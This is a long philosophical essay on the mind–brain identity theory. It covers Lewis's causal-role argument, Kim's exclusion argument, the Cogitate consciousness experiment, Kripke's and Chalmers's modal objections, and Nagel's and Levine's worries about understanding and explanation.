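The first line is a matter of definition, scientists have to discover the second, and the third follows by the logic of identity. The causes and effects in the role can include other experiences. In particular, Lewis thinks we can notice our experiences because they tend to cause further experiences about them. Lewis's *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) treats our everyday beliefs about the mind as a theory, a kind of "folk science", that defines all mental states together by their places in it.

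Lewis also has an answer to the idea of a painful by-product. A machine's "power on" light may shine whenever its motor runs, but the current, not the light, makes the motor run. A non-physical by-product of B would likewise not cause wincing, so by Lewis's definition it would not be a toothache. Lewis doesn't deny that such by-products could exist, but says no one would have any motive for believing in them.

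Critics mostly reject the first premise. *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, a review of Kim's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports his view that felt qualities have no such definition. Being unlocked is only a matter of what a lock does, but Ruth seems to use "toothache" to mean the thing that hurts, not just whatever makes her hold her jaw. A dualist can therefore grant that B has all the causes and effects but say that Lewis has called the wrong thing "toothache".

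This is a serious objection, and Lewis doesn't try to prove his first premise. But if the hurting had no physical effects, as the dualist holds, Ruth would say "It hurts" even if nothing hurt, and her saying so would be no evidence that anything did. We can find this unacceptable even if we don't think toothache is defined by its causes and effects.

The argument supports type identity, since Lewis says in a note that he means universals by "experiences" and "states", and many people can share a universal. But the identity holds only "for these locks", because a lock of another design might have no discs, and being unlocked would then be some other state. Likewise, the conclusion about toothache holds only for creatures in which B occupies the role. This is the limited type identity that Lewis later stated for human beings and Martians.

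### The completeness of physics

We can keep Lewis's premise about physics and replace his definition with the more modest claim that toothaches have effects. David Papineau has defended an argument of this kind, and Kim's exclusion argument is closely related. For Ruth's toothache, it goes as follows:

1. The toothache caused Ruth's hand to move to her jaw.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
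3. The movement of her hand did not have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So the toothache was a physical cause of the movement.

The second premise is the causal completeness of physics. (If the laws of physics give only probabilities, the premise is that physical causes fix the probability of each effect.) Physiologists who study why a muscle contracts find nerve impulses and chemical changes, and have not found a step that needs a non-physical cause. This evidence is good but indirect, since nobody has traced a movement like Ruth's through every neuron involved. Some dualists reject the premise, including the neurophysiologist John Eccles, who believed that the mind acts on the brain.

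The third premise allows for occasional exceptions. For example, two marksmen may hit a victim at the same moment with bullets that would each have been fatal alone. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every action someone took because of a pain had two separate causes like this. *Materialist and Panexperientialist Physician*, a critique of Kim's work, quotes his general principle that "No event can be given more than one complete and independent explanation".

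The main objection, from defenders of constitution, is that a toothache and the process it is made of are too closely related to count as "independent", so both can cause the movement without coincidence. The argument is therefore much better at excluding a separate non-physical cause than at excluding constitution. To exclude constitution as well, an identity theorist has to show that a toothache constituted by a brain process could have no effects of its own.

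Stated this way, the argument supports only token identity. Tuesday's toothache was some physical event, but Wednesday's could have been a physical event of another kind. Kim's version is about properties. Mendola (2022) explains in *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument* that its conclusion is that if physicalism is true, mental properties have effects only when they are identical to physical properties. To get this stronger result, we have to ask which property of Tuesday's event made Ruth's hand move. If its hurting made the hand move, and only its physical properties could have moved it, then its hurting was one of its physical properties.

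Kim did not draw that conclusion about pain. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he reasoned that a mental property can have effects only if we can define it by a causal role. Felt qualities have no such definition, so he concluded that they have no effects. But this requirement seems mistaken. If toothache is B, it has all of B's effects, whether or not anyone can define it by them. Kim's view does show that, given that physics is complete, either how a toothache feels is something physical or it makes no difference to what Ruth does.

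### Identities that guide research

William Bechtel and Robert McCauley think that philosophers look for identities at the wrong stage of an inquiry. Scientists do not first establish a perfect correlation and then ask what it means. According to a passage that Polák and Marvan quote, "These hypothetical identities are not the conclusions of scientific research but the premises". Bechtel and McCauley call their view the heuristic identity theory, and we can put their argument in this way:

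1. Scientists often propose early in their work that two things are one.
2. By Leibniz's law, whatever they know about one should then be true of the other, which gives them new predictions to test.
3. An identity that keeps leading to successful research earns its place in science, as other hypotheses do.
4. Identities between mental and neural processes lead to successful research.
5. So scientists are entitled to accept them, and to revise them as they learn more.

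Eronen gives an example from vision research. In 1969 Barlow and Levick described "luminance units" in the retinas of cats. These cells made up less than 1% of the retina's output cells, responded sluggishly, and responded more strongly as the light got brighter. Other researchers later found rare cells in mammals that contain a light-sensitive pigment, melanopsin, and respond in much the same way. The obvious hypothesis is that the two groups are the same kind of cell. It gives researchers a reason to check whether everything they know about one group is true of the other. A claim that the two are correlated would not give them the same reason.

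Some scientists worry that assuming an identity from the start will bias the data. Polák and Marvan mention David Gamez, who thinks researchers should be able to gather data on the correlates of consciousness without taking sides. Polák and Marvan reply that a hypothesis of identity does not harm the search and encourages researchers to compare experiences more closely with brain processes. Complete neutrality may not be possible. Davoody Beni (2026) argues in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning* that inference to the best explanation always relies on some prior theory.

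A bigger problem is that a useful assumption can be false. Sailors can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth. A dualist could similarly advise neuroscientists to proceed as if toothache were B, because a strict law would make the two match in every measurable respect. Eronen asks what new tests the identity of a felt quality with a neural property would suggest, and it is hard to think of one that such a law would not also suggest. The argument gives scientists a good reason to work with type identities, since they want results that apply to more than one person on one occasion, but it gives them less reason to believe that the identities are true.

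### How scientists look for neural correlates

Neuroscientists usually say they are looking for the neural correlates of consciousness. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* (2024) quotes a standard definition of these correlates, by Christof Koch and colleagues, as the minimum neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a specific conscious percept. Some researchers look for the correlate of a particular experience, such as seeing red, while others look for what makes the difference between being conscious and being unconscious.

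"Minimum" excludes activity that isn't necessary for the experience. For example, light on the retina normally leads to visual experiences, but *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* (2023) explains that the retina would not be part of the correlate if scientists could produce the same experience by stimulating other cells while silencing the retina.

Experimenters mostly compare trials in which people consciously see something with trials in which they don't, while keeping the stimulus the same. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review of recordings from inside the human brain, lists several ways to do this. Experimenters can quickly follow a picture with another that masks it, or make a picture so faint that people see it only some of the time. They can also show each eye a different picture, a method called binocular rivalry. People then see first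 one picture and then the other, although neither picture changes. Brain activity that changes with what people see is a candidate for the correlate.

This method finds too much. *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness* (2014) points out that studies of rivalry have found a wide range of activity that follows what people see, and that not all of it need be part of the experience. Some of it may prepare the way for the experience, and some may result from it. People who have to report what they see also have to pay attention to it, think about it and prepare an answer, so some researchers try to infer what people experience without asking them, for example from other behaviour or from brain data (*The No-Report Paradigm*, 2022).

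Better experiments can remove more of these extras. But even with a perfect list of minimal sufficient conditions, we would not know whether each item is the experience, causes it, or accompanies it by a law of nature. Francis Crick, who helped start this research, chose the word "correlate" because it leaves that question open.

Polák and Marvan argue that materialists, at least, can rule out causation. Some neuroscientists say that a neural correlate causes the experience, and Polák and Marvan quote one group who write that it is either "directly causing" or "identical with" the experience, as if the difference did not matter. Their argument against the causal reading goes as follows:

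1. A cause and its effect are always distinct.
2. So if neural process N₁ causes a pain, the pain is not N₁.
3. If materialism is true, the pain must itself exist in some material form, which will be a brain process, N₂.
4. N₂, not N₁, is then the process that researchers were looking for.

N₁ is only an earlier neural event that leads to the pain, like the firing of the C-fibres in Ruth's tooth. Polák and Marvan call the relation between earlier and later neural events "horizontal", and the relation between a brain event and the experience that occurs with it "vertical". They conclude that vertical relations cannot be causal.

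This is a good argument against materialists who say that the brain "produces" consciousness the way a kettle produces steam. It doesn't work against dualists, who reject the third step and can say that N₁ causes a non-physical pain. It also doesn't establish identity, because a materialist could say that N₂ constitutes or realizes the pain. Polák and Marvan admit they have no decisive argument against these alternatives, and prefer identity because they see no advantage in the others. They quote the neuroscientist Morten Overgaard, who says that evidence linking an experience to activity in the visual cortex does not seem to show whether the two are identical.

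### The Cogitate test

Identity theorists also need to know which kind of brain process to identify with experience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* reports that a 2022 review listed 22 biological theories of consciousness and a broader 2024 count found more than 200. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a large test of two leading theories in *Nature*.

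According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of information when the brain suddenly amplifies and broadcasts it across a wide network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. Supporters call this amplification "ignition". According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how far a network influences itself as a whole, and each experience is identical to a causal structure. Its supporters expect the relevant network to lie mainly towards the back of the cortex.

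Supporters of both theories helped design the test and agreed in advance on what would count against each theory, while neutral teams collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports on 256 participants. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

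The participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image faced forwards, left or right and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials, the participants watched for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. Images of the other kinds were irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could separate seeing an image from acting on it.

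| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | The prefrontal cortex, among other areas | The back of the cortex, with nothing to gain from adding prefrontal data | Both areas revealed the category of an image, but only the back clearly revealed which way a face was turned. Adding prefrontal data did not help |
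| What happens while an image stays in view? | Prefrontal ignition when it appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back that lasts as long as the image | Prefrontal activity at the start but no ignition at the end. Some lasting activity at the back |
| Which areas synchronize their activity? | Prefrontal areas and areas specialized for faces or objects, briefly | Early visual areas and those specialized areas, throughout | Neither pattern on the planned measure |

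In the patients with electrodes, the researchers could distinguish faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the cortex, and with about 70% using prefrontal activity. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted response at both the start and the end of an image. At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the image lasted. Information there about a face's orientation faded after half a second, although the participants presumably continued to see the orientation.

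Ferrante and colleagues regard the lack of ignition at the end of an image as the biggest problem for workspace theory, and the lack of synchronization as the biggest problem for integrated information theory. The second finding is less secure, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Using a measure they had not planned to rely on, the researchers found brief links between the specialized areas and both the prefrontal cortex and the early visual areas. These links fit workspace theory better, because integrated information theory requires them to last.

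The consortium declined to name a winner. Its results also affect other theories, because several of them make the same predictions about the front or back of the brain. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, conclude that no experiment, however well run, can separate theories that make the same prediction. Scientists are continuing the comparison in monkeys and mice, for which Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

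So nobody can yet replace "B" in "toothache is B" with the name of an agreed kind of brain process. This doesn't refute the identity theory, since the arguments from simplicity, causal roles and the completeness of physics don't depend on which process it is. But even if one theory of consciousness clearly won, it might not supply the kind that a type identity theorist wants. Ferrante and colleagues tested each theory's claims about where in the brain consciousness occurs, and say that supporters could change the location while keeping the theory's central idea. For workspace theory, that idea is that information is broadcast, and a system without neurons might also be able to broadcast information. If broadcasting is what matters, the theory's success would support functionalism at least as much as the claim that experiences are a kind of brain process.

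## Whether the identity could have been false

Suppose neuroscientists settle which brain process B is, and we accept that toothache is B. We would have learned this from experiments whose results we could not have known in advance. Place and Smart inferred that such an identity is contingent, meaning that it is true but could have been false. Place counts statements that "have to be verified by observation" as contingent, including his own thesis. Smart considers the objection that present-day physiology may prove as mistaken as the ancient theory that tied the mind to the heart. He agrees that this is possible, just as scientists might one day give up the electrical account of lightning, but he does not think it damages his view, because he thinks identities can be contingent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reason: "We had to find out that the identity holds."

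Place's later survey, *Identity Theories*, traces the doctrine of contingent identity to Frege's distinction between sense and reference. If two expressions differ in sense, it can seem that they only happen to refer to the same thing.

### Two questions about a truth

In lectures in January 1970, Kripke argued that this reasoning confuses two questions. One is whether people can know something without observing the world (a priori) or only by observing it (a posteriori). The other is whether it could have been otherwise, regardless of what anyone knows. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody in the room knew whether it was true. But if it is true, it could not have been false, and if it is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes and could not have been. So not knowing whether something is true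 doesn't show that it could have been otherwise.

The two distinctions give four combinations:

| | Could not have been false | Could have been false |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowable without observation** | A square has four sides | Stick S is one metre long, for someone who defines a metre as the length of S at a certain time |
| **Knowable only by observation** | Hesperus is Phosphorus | Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals |

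Someone who uses stick S as the standard of length doesn't need to measure it to know its length, but the stick would have been longer at that time if someone had heated it. Place and Smart did not allow for truths that we can discover only by observation but that could not have been false, such as the truth that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If toothache is B, an identity theorist has to count that as a truth of this kind.

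### The proof

The proof that identities are necessary takes three lines, with □ again for "it is necessary that":

1. ∀x □(x = x)
2. ∀x∀y [x = y → (□(x = x) → □(x = y))]
3. ∀x∀y [x = y → □(x = y)]

By the first line, everything is necessarily identical with itself. The second applies Leibniz's law to the property of being necessarily identical with x. If x has that property and y is x, then y has it too. The third line follows from the other two. (Since many things might not have existed, we should take "necessarily" to mean "in every possible situation in which the thing exists".)

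Kripke argues that there can be no counterexample to the claim that identical things are necessarily identical. Two different things wouldn't be a counterexample because they aren't identical, and a single thing couldn't have failed to be itself.

A critic can still deny that "being necessarily identical with x" expresses a property that a thing has however we refer to it. Gibbard denied this in the case of the statue and the clay. Kripke thinks ordinary speakers would find the denial strange. Someone who points to Richard Nixon and says "That's the guy who might have lost" is talking about the man himself. It would be odd to reply that he might have lost if we describe him as Nixon, but not if we describe him as the winner.

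### Names and descriptions

Some identity statements are still contingent. The first Postmaster General of the United States was the inventor of bifocals, since Benjamin Franklin was both, but one man might have run the post office and another invented bifocals. This doesn't conflict with the proof, which is about things rather than the expressions we use for them. Franklin could not have been anyone else, even if he had never fit either description.

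Kripke calls an expression a rigid designator if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "The US President in 1970" is not rigid, because Hubert Humphrey might have been President that year. "Nixon" is rigid, because no one else could have been Nixon, although Nixon might have had a different name. If the expressions on both sides of a true identity statement are rigid, the statement is necessarily true.

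"Hesperus is Phosphorus" is such a statement. According to Kripke, it seems that astronomers might have found two planets because someone could have had the evidence they started with, a bright body in the evening and a bright body in the morning, while looking at two different bodies. In that situation, people might have given the two names to other things, but Venus would still have been Venus. Smart's version, which uses "the Evening Star" and "the Morning Star", is contingent if we read these phrases as descriptions of where a body appears, and necessary if we read them as names.

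Identity theorists can accept all this and stop calling their theory contingent. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* (Polák 2022) reports that Polger and Shapiro do so, treating mind–brain identities as necessary truths that only observation can reveal. But they can then no longer agree with critics that pain could exist without the brain process, because if toothache is B, no one could have one without the other. Identity theorists used to grant Descartes that the mind could exist without the body but deny that the two are distinct. Kripke calls holding both "plainly inadmissible".

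### Heat and pain

It seems possible to have the experience without the brain process, or the brain process without the experience. An identity theorist need not worry about this if there is a good explanation of why it seems possible, and Kripke gives one for heat. Heat is the motion of molecules and, by the same reasoning as before, could not have been anything else, yet we feel that it could. Kripke explains that we pick out heat by a sensation it causes in us, S, and that molecular motion might not have caused S. There might have been creatures who felt S in the presence of something else and felt nothing when molecules moved faster. When we think we are imagining heat without molecular motion, we are really imagining S without molecular motion.

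His argument against identifying pain with the stimulation of C-fibres is that no such explanation is available:

1. "Pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are both rigid.
2. So if pain is C-fibre stimulation, neither could occur without the other.
3. It seems that either could occur without the other.
4. If this is an illusion like the one about heat, we must be confusing pain with the way pain feels.
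5. But whatever feels like pain is pain, and whatever doesn't feel like pain isn't.
6. So it is not an illusion of that sort, and unless there is another way to explain it away, pain is not C-fibre stimulation.

The fifth step marks the difference between the two cases:

| | Heat | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| How do we pick it out? | By a sensation that it causes | By how it feels |
| Could it occur without anyone's feeling it? | Yes, a fire is hot even if nobody is there | No |
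| Could something else feel exactly like it? | Yes | No, that would be pain too |

Kripke also makes the argument by asking what God would have to do to create the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving. Making creatures who feel this motion as heat is a further task. To create C-fibre stimulation, God only has to make creatures whose C-fibres can be stimulated. It seems that God would then have to do something else to make the stimulation hurt, and could have made it tickle instead, or feel like nothing. If making it hurt is a further task, the stimulation can exist without the pain, so they are not identical.

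C-fibres are the wrong candidate, but that doesn't affect the argument, since the same questions arise about B. The argument does depend on the claim that pain must be felt, which Polák rejects. He thinks the contrast between heat and pain arises because people conventionally use "heat" for something outside the mind and "pain" for a feeling. We could instead use "pain" for damage to the body, as we use "heat" for molecular motion. The feeling of pain would then be just one way we detect the damage. He cites surveys suggesting that many people without philosophical training already think of pains as states of injured body parts and accept that some pains go unfelt.

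This doesn't help the identity theorist much. If "pain" means damage to a tooth, Kripke can restate his argument in terms of the feeling of pain, which is what identity theorists say is a brain process. The same goes for heat. Nobody thinks the feeling of heat is molecular motion in the fire, and whether that feeling is a brain process is as hard a question as whether pain is. In a note, Polák acknowledges that Kripke may simply mean the feeling. He also mentions David Rosenthal's more radical view that a pain can have its painful quality without being conscious. If that is right, the identity theorist can restrict the identity claim to conscious pains, but Kripke can restrict his argument in the same way.

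Polák also objects that we have no reason to think the same pattern of neural activity would occur whether or not someone was in pain. This is true of actual brains, but Kripke claims only that B could have occurred without pain, not that it ever does. Even a perfect correlation between B and pain wouldn't refute that claim.

### One particular toothache

Kripke argues separately about particular pains. For Ruth's toothache on Tuesday and process N, the argument is as follows:

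1. Ruth's toothache could not have existed without being a pain.
2. Process N could have existed without being a pain.
3. So there is something true of the toothache that is not true of N.
4. By Leibniz's law, the toothache is not N.

Kripke's argument doesn't depend on kinds of pain, so identifying only token pains with token brain events doesn't avoid it. Kripke says in a footnote that it applies to Davidson's view. Saying that N merely constitutes the toothache doesn't avoid the argument either. On Pereboom's version of that view, for example, N guarantees the toothache, which is false if N could have occurred without pain. In another footnote, Kripke points out that similar difficulties arise for the view that a person is "nothing over and above" a body, as a statue is nothing over and above its matter.

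An identity theorist might reject the first premise. Just as Franklin was an inventor but might not have been one, perhaps the event that was Ruth's toothache might not have been a pain. Kripke thinks many identity theorists are committed to this. If a brain state's causal role is what makes it a pain, and it might not have had that role, then it might not have been a pain, or even a mental state. He finds this "self-evidently absurd", and asks readers to consider whether a particular pain they once had could have existed without being a sensation.

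Soames shows in *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity* that the first premise doesn't follow from the rigidity of the word "pain", though Kripke sometimes writes as if it did. "Blue" is rigid, because it stands for the same colour whatever possible situation we are talking about, but Mary's blue eyes might have been brown. Likewise, "pain" could stand for the same property in every situation even if some things that have this property might have lacked it. So the argument about tokens needs the first premise as a separate assumption. The assumption is plausible, though, because it is hard to see what would be left of Ruth's toothache without the hurting.

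The second premise is easier to resist. Soames supports it with the case of someone whose brain contains additional "D-fibres", which counteract the usual effects of C-fibres. The same C-fibres fire as in an ordinary headache, but the person feels pleasure. This gives us good reason to deny that C-fibre stimulation is always painful. But the case depends on a difference in the rest of the brain, and an identity theorist will say that the rest of the brain, or some of it, is part of the process that is the pain. If N includes everything in Ruth's brain that makes a difference to how she feels, we can't make N painless by adding fibres, since adding them would change N. We would have to suppose that exactly the same activity in exactly the same sort of brain didn't hurt. Many people can suppose this. But if the toothache is N, they are supposing that a toothache might not have hurt, and the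 identity theorist can ask what reason they have to think that possible.

Kripke says that N could not have existed without a quite specific arrangement of brain cells, but it seems that Ruth's toothache could have. The identity theorist can reply, as with the claim that her toothache could have involved a P2 process, that we are imagining a different toothache that feels the same. Only a type identity theorist has to say that every such ache requires B.

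### Could "pain" have stood for something else?

Lewis and Armstrong can reject the first step of the argument about types. On their view, "pain" means roughly "the state that occupies the pain role". This description, like "the US President in 1970", could have fitted something else. Polák reports that Lewis argued in 1980 that "pain" is not rigid, and that pain can therefore be one brain state in our world but might have been another. This would preserve the contingent identity that Place and Smart believed in.

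Soames gives a more detailed version. Suppose "pain" stands for the internal state by which an organism perceives injury to its body, and which normally makes it act to limit the injury and want to avoid similar ones. Suppose also that C-fibre stimulation plays this role in human beings. If evolution had gone slightly differently, stimulation of other fibres, "B-fibres", might have played the role instead. On these assumptions, "Human pain is C-fibre stimulation" is true but contingent.

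Speaks (2018), in *Kripke's argument against materialism*, explains why this may not be enough. If "pain" is not rigid, we can restate the argument with an expression that is. Ruth could attend to what she feels and name that feeling "Q", whatever role it has. If Q is B, then it is necessarily B, and we can ask again whether B could occur without feeling that way.

Someone who defines pain by its role can answer in two ways. They can say that B would still feel the same without the role, but then how pain feels doesn't depend on its role, and the definition has left out the feeling. Or they can say that B would not hurt without the role, but then the state Ruth is in might not have hurt, which Kripke finds absurd. Lewis could accept the second answer, because for him being in pain is just being in a state with the right role. But that again relies on the definition that many critics of his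 argument for the identity theory reject.

An example from Soames casts doubt on the definition. He imagines creatures who detect injuries through something that seems to them like pleasant music. The music gets louder as the injury gets worse, changes with the injury's location, and leads them to protect themselves much as pain leads us to. He isn't confident that these creatures feel pain. If they don't, a state can have the role without being pain.

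### Two ways of imagining

A more promising reply gives a different explanation of why the identity seems contingent. Nagel (1974) proposed it in a footnote to *What is it like to be a bat?*, and Christopher Hill later developed it. Nagel distinguishes two ways of imagining something. To imagine it perceptually, we put ourselves in a state like the one we would be in if we perceived it. To imagine it sympathetically, we put ourselves in a state that resembles the thing itself. We can imagine only mental events and states in this second way.

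Suppose we try to imagine Ruth's toothache without N. We imagine the toothache sympathetically, by calling up something like an ache. At the same time, we imagine perceptually that N is absent, perhaps by picturing a brain scan with nothing lit up in the relevant area. The first act doesn't interfere with the second, so we succeed. We can also imagine N without the toothache, by picturing the activity and calling up no ache. Nagel concludes that the connection between the toothache and N will seem contingent even if it is necessary, because the two kinds of imagination are independent.

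This reply answers Kripke's challenge without treating pain like heat, because it allows that whatever feels like pain is pain. We mistakenly think the identity could have been false because we combine two acts of imagination, not because we confuse pain with something that merely feels like it.

We can also imagine the sound of a trumpet while picturing an empty room, and trumpets really can be silent, so the independence of two acts of imagination doesn't show that what we imagine is impossible. This is no objection to Nagel's explanation, which only has to show that being able to imagine something is poor evidence that it is possible. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees whatever the weather, it may sometimes be right, but we learn nothing about the weather from reading it. Likewise, if we could imagine the toothache without N whether or not they were identical, we learn nothing about whether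 they are identical from being able to imagine it.

Nagel does not go on to defend the identity theory. Like Kripke, he finds it incomprehensible, without further explanation, that a brain state should necessarily feel a certain way. His account of the illusion also has a gap. He mentions a third kind of imagination, which he calls symbolic, and says he won't try to explain how it works. A critic may say that supposing N to be painless is more like following a description than forming images. Someone can read a complete physical account of Ruth, find nothing in it that implies she is in pain, and conclude that there could have been a person who fitted the account and felt nothing. This reasoning doesn't depend on picturing a brain scan.

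### Conceiving of the impossible

Identity theorists can reply to this critic that we can coherently conceive of things that are not possible. Soames argues that Kripke's own work shows why. We can conceive of the universe being in a state that it could never have been in, but that we would need evidence to rule out. The states the universe could have been in are only some of the ones we can conceive of in this way.

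Soames considers the story about heat unnecessary because he denies that we first notice a sensation and then define heat as whatever causes it. We perceive heat directly, by moving close to a fire, as he perceives his dog Lilly by looking at her. Lilly could not have existed without being an animal, but nobody could know without evidence that she is an animal and not, say, a robot. When he conceives of Lilly as something other than an animal, he is thinking of Lilly, not a robot that looks like her, and what he conceives is impossible. It seems possible only because he needed evidence to rule it out. An identity theorist can say the same about pain without C-fibre stimulation. Polák quotes a similar reply from Polger, who calls the apparent contingency "an illusion that can be explained by appeal to our epistemic situation".

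Soames is right that Kripke needs another reason to think that pain and the brain process could really occur without each other. But anyone who makes a false identity claim that we can't refute by reasoning alone could give the same reply. Someone who insisted that Hesperus is Mars could say that Hesperus without Mars is conceivable but impossible. We reject the claim that Hesperus is Mars because we have observed the two planets, and the identity theorist likewise needs positive evidence, such as the arguments from simplicity and from the completeness of physics. Soames concludes that Kripke's arguments are inconclusive, but he doesn't conclude that Kripke was wrong to reject the theory.

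Kripke's conclusion is also cautious. He thinks his arguments "tell heavily against the usual forms of materialism", but in a note he calls some of the positive arguments for the identity theory "highly compelling" and admits that he can't answer them. He adds that rejecting the theory doesn't commit him to Descartes's dualism and that he regards the mind–body problem as "wide open and extremely confusing".

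### The two-dimensional argument

Chalmers tries to show that an identity theorist can't defend the theory by separating what is conceivable from what is possible. His argument is called two-dimensional because it uses two ways of applying a word to an imagined situation. Suppose the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers were XYZ, a compound other than H2O. If our own world turned out to be like that, "water" would stand for XYZ, and "Water is not H2O" would be true. But if we take it as settled that our water is H2O and treat the situation as an alternative to the actual world, the liquid in those rivers is not water. Chalmers calls the first pattern of application a word's primary intension and the second its secondary intension.

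He thinks the familiar cases of something conceivable but impossible all work like the case of water. There could not have been water that was not H2O. But if the possible world with XYZ turned out to be ours, "Water is not H2O" would be true. Learning that water is H2O changes how we describe that world, but it doesn't show that the world is impossible. So he thinks that although we may misdescribe what we conceive of, some possible world always fits it.

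Let P be a complete physical description of our world, including Ruth's brain on Tuesday, and let Q be "Ruth has a toothache". In outline, the argument is:

1. We can conceive without contradiction that P is true and Q is false.
2. So there is a possible world that would make P true and Q false if it turned out to be ours.
3. "Toothache" applies to the same things whether we treat a world as ours or as an alternative, because whatever feels like a toothache is one.
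4. The same holds for the physical terms in P.
5. So there could have been a world physically just like ours in which Ruth had no toothache.
6. If so, her toothache is not a physical process.

The third step restates Kripke's point about pain. With water, we could say that we had misdescribed a possible world, because the two intensions of "water" differ. We can't say the same about toothache, because the two intensions of "toothache" are the same.

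Chalmers allows an exception to the fourth step. Perhaps physicists describe things only by what they do, and those things also have a hidden nature. A world where things with a different hidden nature did the same jobs would fit P if it turned out to be the actual world, but it would not be physically identical to ours, and it might lack toothaches for that reason. Ruth's toothache could then be physical in a broad sense, because it would depend on the hidden nature of matter. This view is close to panpsychism, and few identity theorists have wanted to rely on it.

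Most of them will reject the move from the first step to the second. Chalmers replies that they then need a new kind of necessity. In every uncontroversial case, some possible world matches what we conceive, and they have to say that in the case of pain none does. This is a reasonable demand for an explanation. But the uncontroversial cases all involve things we pick out by how they look, feel or behave, so something else could have looked, felt or behaved the same way. If toothache is B, and Ruth picks it out by its very feel, nothing else could have taken its place. Identity theorists should therefore expect this case to be an exception. The necessity isn't new either, since it is only the necessity of a thing being itself. It is unusual in that we can't work it out from a complete physical description, which identity theorists usually try to explain by the special nature of phenomenal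 concepts.

The step from conceivable to possible can also support the identity theory. Many people can conceive, without finding any contradiction, that toothache is B. If that shows that toothache could be B, then it is B, because two different things could not have been one thing. Chalmers has to answer that such people haven't really conceived of the identity, and that enough reflection would reveal a contradiction. But an identity theorist can say the same about people who claim to conceive of Ruth's brain activity without her toothache. The two conceptions can't both be of something possible, so at least one must leave out something about pain or the brain.

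## Whether the identity can be understood and explained

Someone can be persuaded that toothache is brain process B, perhaps by the completeness of physics, and still have no idea how it could be true. Nagel thinks we are all in this position. A physicalist may reply that the claim "mental events are physical events" is perfectly clear, since everyone knows what "are" means. Nagel answers that this apparent clarity is deceptive.

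### Nagel on "is"

When someone tells us that X is Y, we usually know things that the word "is" doesn't convey. We know what kinds of thing "X" and "Y" refer to, and we have a rough idea of how both terms could refer to the same thing. For example, we can easily see how a planet that appears in the evening at one time of year could appear in the morning at another. If the two terms are very different, we may need a theory to understand how they could refer to one thing. Without the theory, Nagel says, "an air of mysticism" surrounds the identity.

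Nagel's example is the claim that matter is energy. Children hear this at an early age and know what "is" means, but most of them never learn enough physics to understand what makes it true. A pre-Socratic philosopher who said that matter is energy would have been right, but could not have begun to conceive how it might be true. He thinks physicalism has the same status today.

His reason is that experiences are tied to a point of view in a way that other things are not. We can set out the argument as follows:

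1. An organism has experiences if and only if there is something it is like, for that organism, to be that organism.
2. Only a creature that can take up a similar point of view can grasp what this is like. People know that bats find their way by echoes, but they can't imagine how this is for the bat.
3. Creatures with very different senses can grasp the same physical facts.
4. Scientists therefore learn more about the nature of a physical thing by relying less on how it appears to human beings.
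5. This method can't bring us closer to the nature of an experience, because how it is for the subject is the very thing we want to describe.
6. So successful identifications elsewhere in science don't show us how a physical description could be a description of an experience.

A Martian without sight could understand lightning, because there is more to lightning than the way it looks. Scientists can set aside the look of the flash as an effect on human observers, but they can't set aside the hurting of Ruth's toothache in the same way. If "toothache" referred to B through a further feeling that B causes, that feeling would need a physical account too. Max Black raised much the same problem for Smart. Finding a picture in the brain wouldn't help either. Nagel remarks that someone who found a tiny image of the *Mona Lisa* in his brain while looking at the painting would have no reason to identify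 the image with his experience.

The fifth step is open to doubt. A scientist who describes a bat's brain doesn't take up the bat's point of view, but the bat still has one. If the bat's experience is a brain process, the scientist's description refers to that experience, including what it is like for the bat, even though nobody can learn what it is like by reading the description. Nagel could accept this and still object that we don't understand how a description of neurons could refer to what an experience is like.

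Nagel does not conclude that physicalism is false. Suppose someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. If the safe has been shut the whole time, this person has reason to believe that the butterfly is, or once was, the caterpillar, without having any idea in what sense this might be so. Nagel thinks Davidson's argument about causes may put us in a similar position, and that we have some reason to believe that sensations are physical processes.

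The example also shows what we lack when we have evidence without understanding. Nagel mentions that the caterpillar might instead have contained a tiny winged parasite that ate it and grew into the butterfly. The shut safe proves that nothing came in from outside, but it doesn't rule out the parasite. In the same way, the completeness of physics counts against a non-physical cause of Ruth's movements, but it leaves open whether her toothache is B or is only made of it.

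Nagel suggests leaving the brain aside for a while and looking for an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to creatures that can't have them. Telling a blind person that red is like the sound of a trumpet is of little use, but Nagel thinks the structure of perception might be easier to convey. In a later essay, *The Psychophysical Nexus* (2002), he looks for a way to treat the felt side of experience as real and irreducible without accepting dualism.

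### The explanatory gap

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, turns Kripke's argument against the identity theory into an argument about explanation. He agrees with Kripke that "Pain is the firing of C-fibres" seems as though it could be false in a way that "Heat is the motion of molecules" does not. But he concludes that the first statement leaves an explanatory gap even if it is true, not that it is false.

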